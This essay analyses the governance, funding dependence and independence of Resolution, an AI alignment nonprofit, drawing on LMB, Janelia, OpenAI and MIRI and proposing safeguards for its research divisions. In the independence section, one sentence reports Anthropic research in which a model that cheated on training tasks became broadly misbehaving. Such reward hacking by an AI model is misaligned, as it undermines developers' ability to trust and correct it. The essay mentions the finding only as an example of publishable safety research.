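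He might well think so, since he expects superintelligence soon and Gillen doubts that the team's research would be much use if it came soon. After the cut, the team could study whatever it liked with a third less money. Its director could rightly complain that Irving had effectively changed the research direction, and Irving could rightly answer that he had left every research decision to the director.

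OpenAI's experience is a warning about promises of this kind. In July 2023 the company announced a team for aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The promise was unusually specific, but the team had no way to enforce it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

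### Two institutes made of small groups

Biologists have long organised large institutes as collections of small groups. Two of the best known are the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England, and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia.

| | LMB | Janelia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | 1962 | 2006 |
| Main funder | Medical Research Council, a British public body | Howard Hughes Medical Institute, from its endowment |
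| Size of groups | Usually a handful of people | Originally up to about six, plus the leader |
| Funding rules | A core budget that outside experts review every five years | Internal budgets, with renewable terms of about five years for group leaders |
| Results | A dozen Nobel Prizes | Widely used microscopes and sensors, and maps of the fly brain |

LMB began with three divisions, led by John Kendrew, Francis Crick and Frederick Sanger. Max Perutz, who headed the laboratory, chose to be chairman of a governing board rather than a director. The division heads sat on the board, so they shared authority over major decisions about scientific policy, and Perutz had time for his own research. Judging by the launch post, Resolution's directors have no comparable collective power, because each reports to Irving.

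The Medical Research Council was also patient. Perutz began studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937 and determined its structure in 1959. A funder that wanted results within three years would have stopped supporting him long before then.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute borrowed several ideas from LMB for Janelia. It kept groups small so that their leaders would keep doing experiments themselves, and it paid for the research so that they wouldn't spend months applying for grants. Because some jobs were too big for such groups, Janelia also set up project teams with professional staff. These teams made protein sensors that light up when nerve cells fire and, with Google, mapped the connections among about 25,000 cells in a fruit fly's brain. Resolution similarly combines small research divisions with engineers who build things for everyone.

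It is unclear how much of either institute's success came from its structure, because both could recruit excellent scientists and had plenty of money. Eric Betzig of Janelia shared a Nobel Prize in 2014, but he and Harald Hess had first built the prize-winning microscope in Hess's living room before the campus opened. The institutes' record shows that small groups can thrive inside a well-funded institute, but not that the same people would have done worse elsewhere.

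### Urgent work with one donor

LMB and Janelia each depended mainly on one funder, as Resolution does, but their funders were more durable. LMB's spends public money, Janelia's has an endowment of many billions of dollars, and both committed to supporting groups for about five years at a time. Coefficient Giving could also commit for that long, but Resolution's founders expect superintelligence to arrive before a five-year review.

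Resolution can't follow LMB's example in all its areas and also move at the speed of an AI company. If superintelligence is three years away, a director who protects a failing project for two years has used most of the time available. But closing the project after six months may lose something like Perutz's haemoglobin work, which looked hopeless for far longer than that.

The organisation could still guarantee each division a minimum budget. Promising the Agent Foundations team its full $3 million a year for the next eighteen months, whatever happened elsewhere, would cost $4.5 million, or about 4% of the grant's $108 million base. If the organisation spent $50 million a year, the same promise to every division would cost $75 million and leave little for new opportunities. A guarantee that covered salaries but excluded most computing would cost less and protect the people who are hardest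 to replace.

### The case for independence

The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because they might need to "yell" about bad news. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that he had put this badly, because it made yelling sound like a last resort. He now wants Resolution to publish its obstacles and successes all the time, and to celebrate both equally.

Theorists already do this in some fields. In computer science, P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Three of the most famous results about it are obstacles, or proofs that a whole family of techniques can't settle the question. They save other researchers from wasting years on those techniques. According to Reed's summary of the interview, an obstacle in alignment could justify slowing AI development, shifting resources to other methods or ruling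 out an unsafe way to train a model.

A company has reason to dislike such a result about the method behind its main product, because it might worry customers and investors or help a rival. Still, company labs publish some unflattering work. Irving mentioned research at Anthropic in which a model became somewhat evil in other ways after training on tasks where it could cheat. So researchers can publish some bad news without independence, but they need it most when acting on the news would be expensive, such as by delaying a product the company is about to release.

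The founders' other reason was that the labs neglected some methods, especially theory. Irving said the labs used to dismiss theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't, for cultural and historical reasons. If they start large theory teams, this part of the argument will weaken.

When researchers leave the labs for a nonprofit, the range of views narrows in both places. Irving suspects that people who doubt that good behaviour will generalise tend to leave the labs, so the people who stay are more optimistic. A nonprofit that recruits the doubters will have staff with the opposite bias. It would help if the labs and the nonprofit each asked the other to look for mistakes in their work.

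### Relying on the companies all the same

Resolution's agents run on the companies' models. Its founders expected much of the early work to consist of writing instructions for Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that sells a model to millions of customers would look petty if it cut off one critic, and the critic could switch to a rival's model. The developer of a restricted model, however, chooses each user and can let an agreement lapse without giving a reason. If Resolution comes to depend on such a model, it will be least independent when it has the most powerful tools. It could ask for a written assurance that nothing it publishes will affect its access, and keep enough work on public models to continue if the agreement ends.

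The founders also need the companies to use their results. Resolution wants to give the companies evidence that one training method fails where another works, so that they can try the better one on their own systems. Its founders say no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Working closely with a company would make such a change easier, but a researcher who hopes for the company's future cooperation may soften criticism of it.

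An independent organisation is free to speak, but governments may not listen. Irving found at AISI that some governments listen only to other governments. Officials abroad took work by METR or Apollo more seriously when AISI presented it alongside its own research than they would have if the nonprofits had presented it alone. Resolution's founders gained freedom to criticise when they left government, but lost some of their access to officials. AISI could restore part of that access by presenting Resolution's findings alongside its own.

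Funding also ties safety groups to the AI companies. Bass (2026), in a hostile post on X, claimed that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, held Anthropic shares whose value had grown from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argued that METR and other safety groups depend on this growth and so can't judge Anthropic independently. The figures are Bass's own, and the post wrongly says that Anthropic pays METR, which takes no money from AI companies. The objection applies more strongly to Resolution, whose only funder has received most of its money from the fortune of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

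Even there it doesn't support as much as Bass thinks. Anthropic doesn't control shares that belong to somebody else's foundation, and a shared financial interest is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding. Which findings would serve that interest also varies. Bass believes that general warnings about AI make the companies' models sound impressive and so help their share prices, but a proof against one company's training method would probably hurt that company's share price.

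This dependence could grow if Resolution succeeds. Its founders said they would prepare to raise at least $1 billion, ten times their first target, if they could show that many parallel investigations were going well. In the grant announcement, they named the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's share listing as possible sources of new money for the field. *Open roles*, an OpenAI Foundation job listing, lists experience in striking deals for computing capacity and tokens as a qualification. If the foundation starts giving computing capacity to nonprofits, Resolution might one day get both money and models from organisations tied to the same company.

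### How one institution's failure spreads

If a small group closes, a few people need new jobs and one line of research may stop. A failure at Resolution could interrupt five or more lines at once, and it could have several causes.

The loss of its funder is the simplest case. If Coefficient stopped paying and nobody replaced it, a staff of sixty would be looking for work in the same few months. That is nearly half the posts the field's technical organisations would add in a year at their past rate of growth. Some of the researchers from Timaeus would find their old group much weaker than when they left. Engineers could easily get jobs at companies, and might then never return to alignment. Teams would also lose the organisation's restricted models and shared tools, so even one that found a new home quickly would have to rebuild part of its work.

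A dispute among leaders can do comparable damage even when the organisation still has its funding. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep him out without losing most of the staff. Resolution has no investor like Microsoft, but Irving's reputation is one of the main reasons its founders expect to attract good theorists. If he and the board fell out, every division would have to take sides or wait for the dispute to end.

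A scandal in one division could also damage the reputation of the others. Suppose each of five divisions has a 2% chance a year of a serious scandal, such as leaking a restricted model's output or announcing a false proof of safety. Over three years, the chance of at least one scandal is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. If the five are separate organisations, a scandal hurts mainly the one responsible, and each runs a risk of about 6%. If they are one organisation, all five face the 26% risk, because developers and donors judge them together. Separation protects less than these figures suggest, because outsiders often blame a whole field for one group's mistake. A large organisation can also afford dedicated staff to prevent leaks and check proofs. To bring its overall risk down to 6%, it would have to cut each division's annual risk from 2% to about 0.4%.

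### Two ways to change a mission

OpenAI and MIRI both moved away from what they had set out to do, for very different reasons.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its founders said it would not need to make a financial return. Its leaders later decided that they needed far more computing than donors would pay for. In 2019 they created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but limited what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. Former employees and others objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation and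 removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake and the power to appoint the company's board.

Each of these steps was taken because the previous one had not raised enough money. Resolution also wants large amounts of computing power, but it doesn't train large models and has no popular product, so investors have little reason to seek it out. The precedent would become relevant if donations fell short and Resolution began to sell its automation tools.

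MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy and governance because its leaders came to believe that technical researchers were very unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time, and that the best hope was to persuade governments to stop the race. *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?* dates the move to June 2024, though it had begun the year before. MIRI's two main research agendas had covered how to design reliable agents, how to specify what people value, and how to make a system tolerate errors. MIRI has since advertised for a policy adviser for its Technical Governance Team, preferably in Washington, at $100,000 to $300,000 a year.

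MIRI's theorists lost an institution that put their research first, even though nobody had captured MIRI and its leaders could fairly say that they were pursuing the same aim by other means. Demski and Garrabrant, who had developed much of MIRI's agent foundations work, are now at Resolution. The research survived partly because a handful of theorists need little besides salaries and time. A division that relied on restricted models and a staff of engineers would have found it harder to start again elsewhere.

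Resolution might change in the same way. Irving thinks AI companies should slow down now, and Gillen ranks work on delay above technical research. If two years of research turn up only obstacles, the founders could reasonably decide that their money would do more good in a campaign. Researchers who still believed in their own methods would then be in the same position as MIRI's theorists were. An organisation that has promised to take bad news seriously can't promise never to change its plans in response, so its divisions need some protection in case it does.

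### Safeguards

A board can provide some of it if its members know enough to disagree with Irving and don't depend on him for their jobs. They would need to hear from research directors without Irving present. They should also have a plan for the weeks after a dismissal, including who would lead the research and whether the funder would stay, since OpenAI's directors evidently lacked one.

Boards can also delegate some of their powers. *Beyond the Board* (2019) describes a Texas church whose directors were all members of its staff. The church set up an independent committee to decide their pay. A charity in Maryland had an outside lawyer approve a deal in which one of its directors had an interest. Resolution could use a similar committee to settle disputes between a division and central management, for instance over a sudden budget cut. The committee's decisions would need to be binding,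 because otherwise Irving could ignore them.

The rules that give directors their autonomy would also be stronger in Resolution's bylaws than in a launch post. In *Board Resolution* (2025), the board of Resist, a small American foundation, decided that employees would primarily direct the foundation's strategy and policies, and that the board would amend the bylaws accordingly. A board can usually amend bylaws again, but it has to do so formally, with its members' names attached. Giving each division a board seat would help less than it might appear, because every board member owes loyalty to the whole organisation.

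Outside review is the part of LMB's system that Resolution could most easily copy. Five years between reviews is too long, but three or four outsiders could spend a week with each division every year. At least one reviewer should come from a rival approach. RESI, whose researchers organise the institute themselves, could supply reviewers who share Resolution's interest in theory but come mostly from cryptography. The reviewers could publish a short report, which would give Coefficient a second opinion on Resolution, which otherwise supplies most of the information about itself.

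Open publication lets anyone outside the institution review its work. It also preserves the work if the institution fails, because another group can continue from a published theorem. MIRI, by contrast, kept most of its new research private by default from late 2018. Two years later it announced that its main new line of work had largely failed, and outsiders had had little chance to notice the problem or learn from it. Resolution publishes by default, but its review for possible misuse could be abused to withhold embarrassing results that also look dangerous. A time limit on delays would help, as would an outside reviewer who could see whatever was withheld.

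A funder that pays in stages can make later payments depend on such safeguards. Coefficient could add a condition about the outside reviews to its existing ones on hiring and computing, or ask for evidence that no division had lost its budget without notice. This would give a single donor more power, so the conditions should cover how Resolution makes decisions and leave the choice of research to the researchers.

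The strongest protection for a division is a practical way to leave. Its members can already resign, and California, where most of them work, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining or founding a competitor. But five people who resign together take no money with them and may leave behind unpublished notes, code and data. An exit agreement could promise them copies of their own work and a year of their budget. A nonprofit can't give charitable money to departing staff as a gift, but it can make a grant to another charity that hosts them. For the Agent Foundations team, the grant would be about $3 million on the budget assumed earlier. Access to restricted models would transfer only if the developer agreed.

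A division with that right would rarely need to use it. Irving would think harder before cutting its budget if the team could leave with a year's funding, and the board would hear about a serious quarrel early. But a director might threaten to leave in every argument, or two divisions might leave at once and take the money for shared security and engineering with them. Resolution could limit these risks by requiring six months' notice and allowing a funded exit only after it changes its mission, closes a research area or makes a large budget cut.
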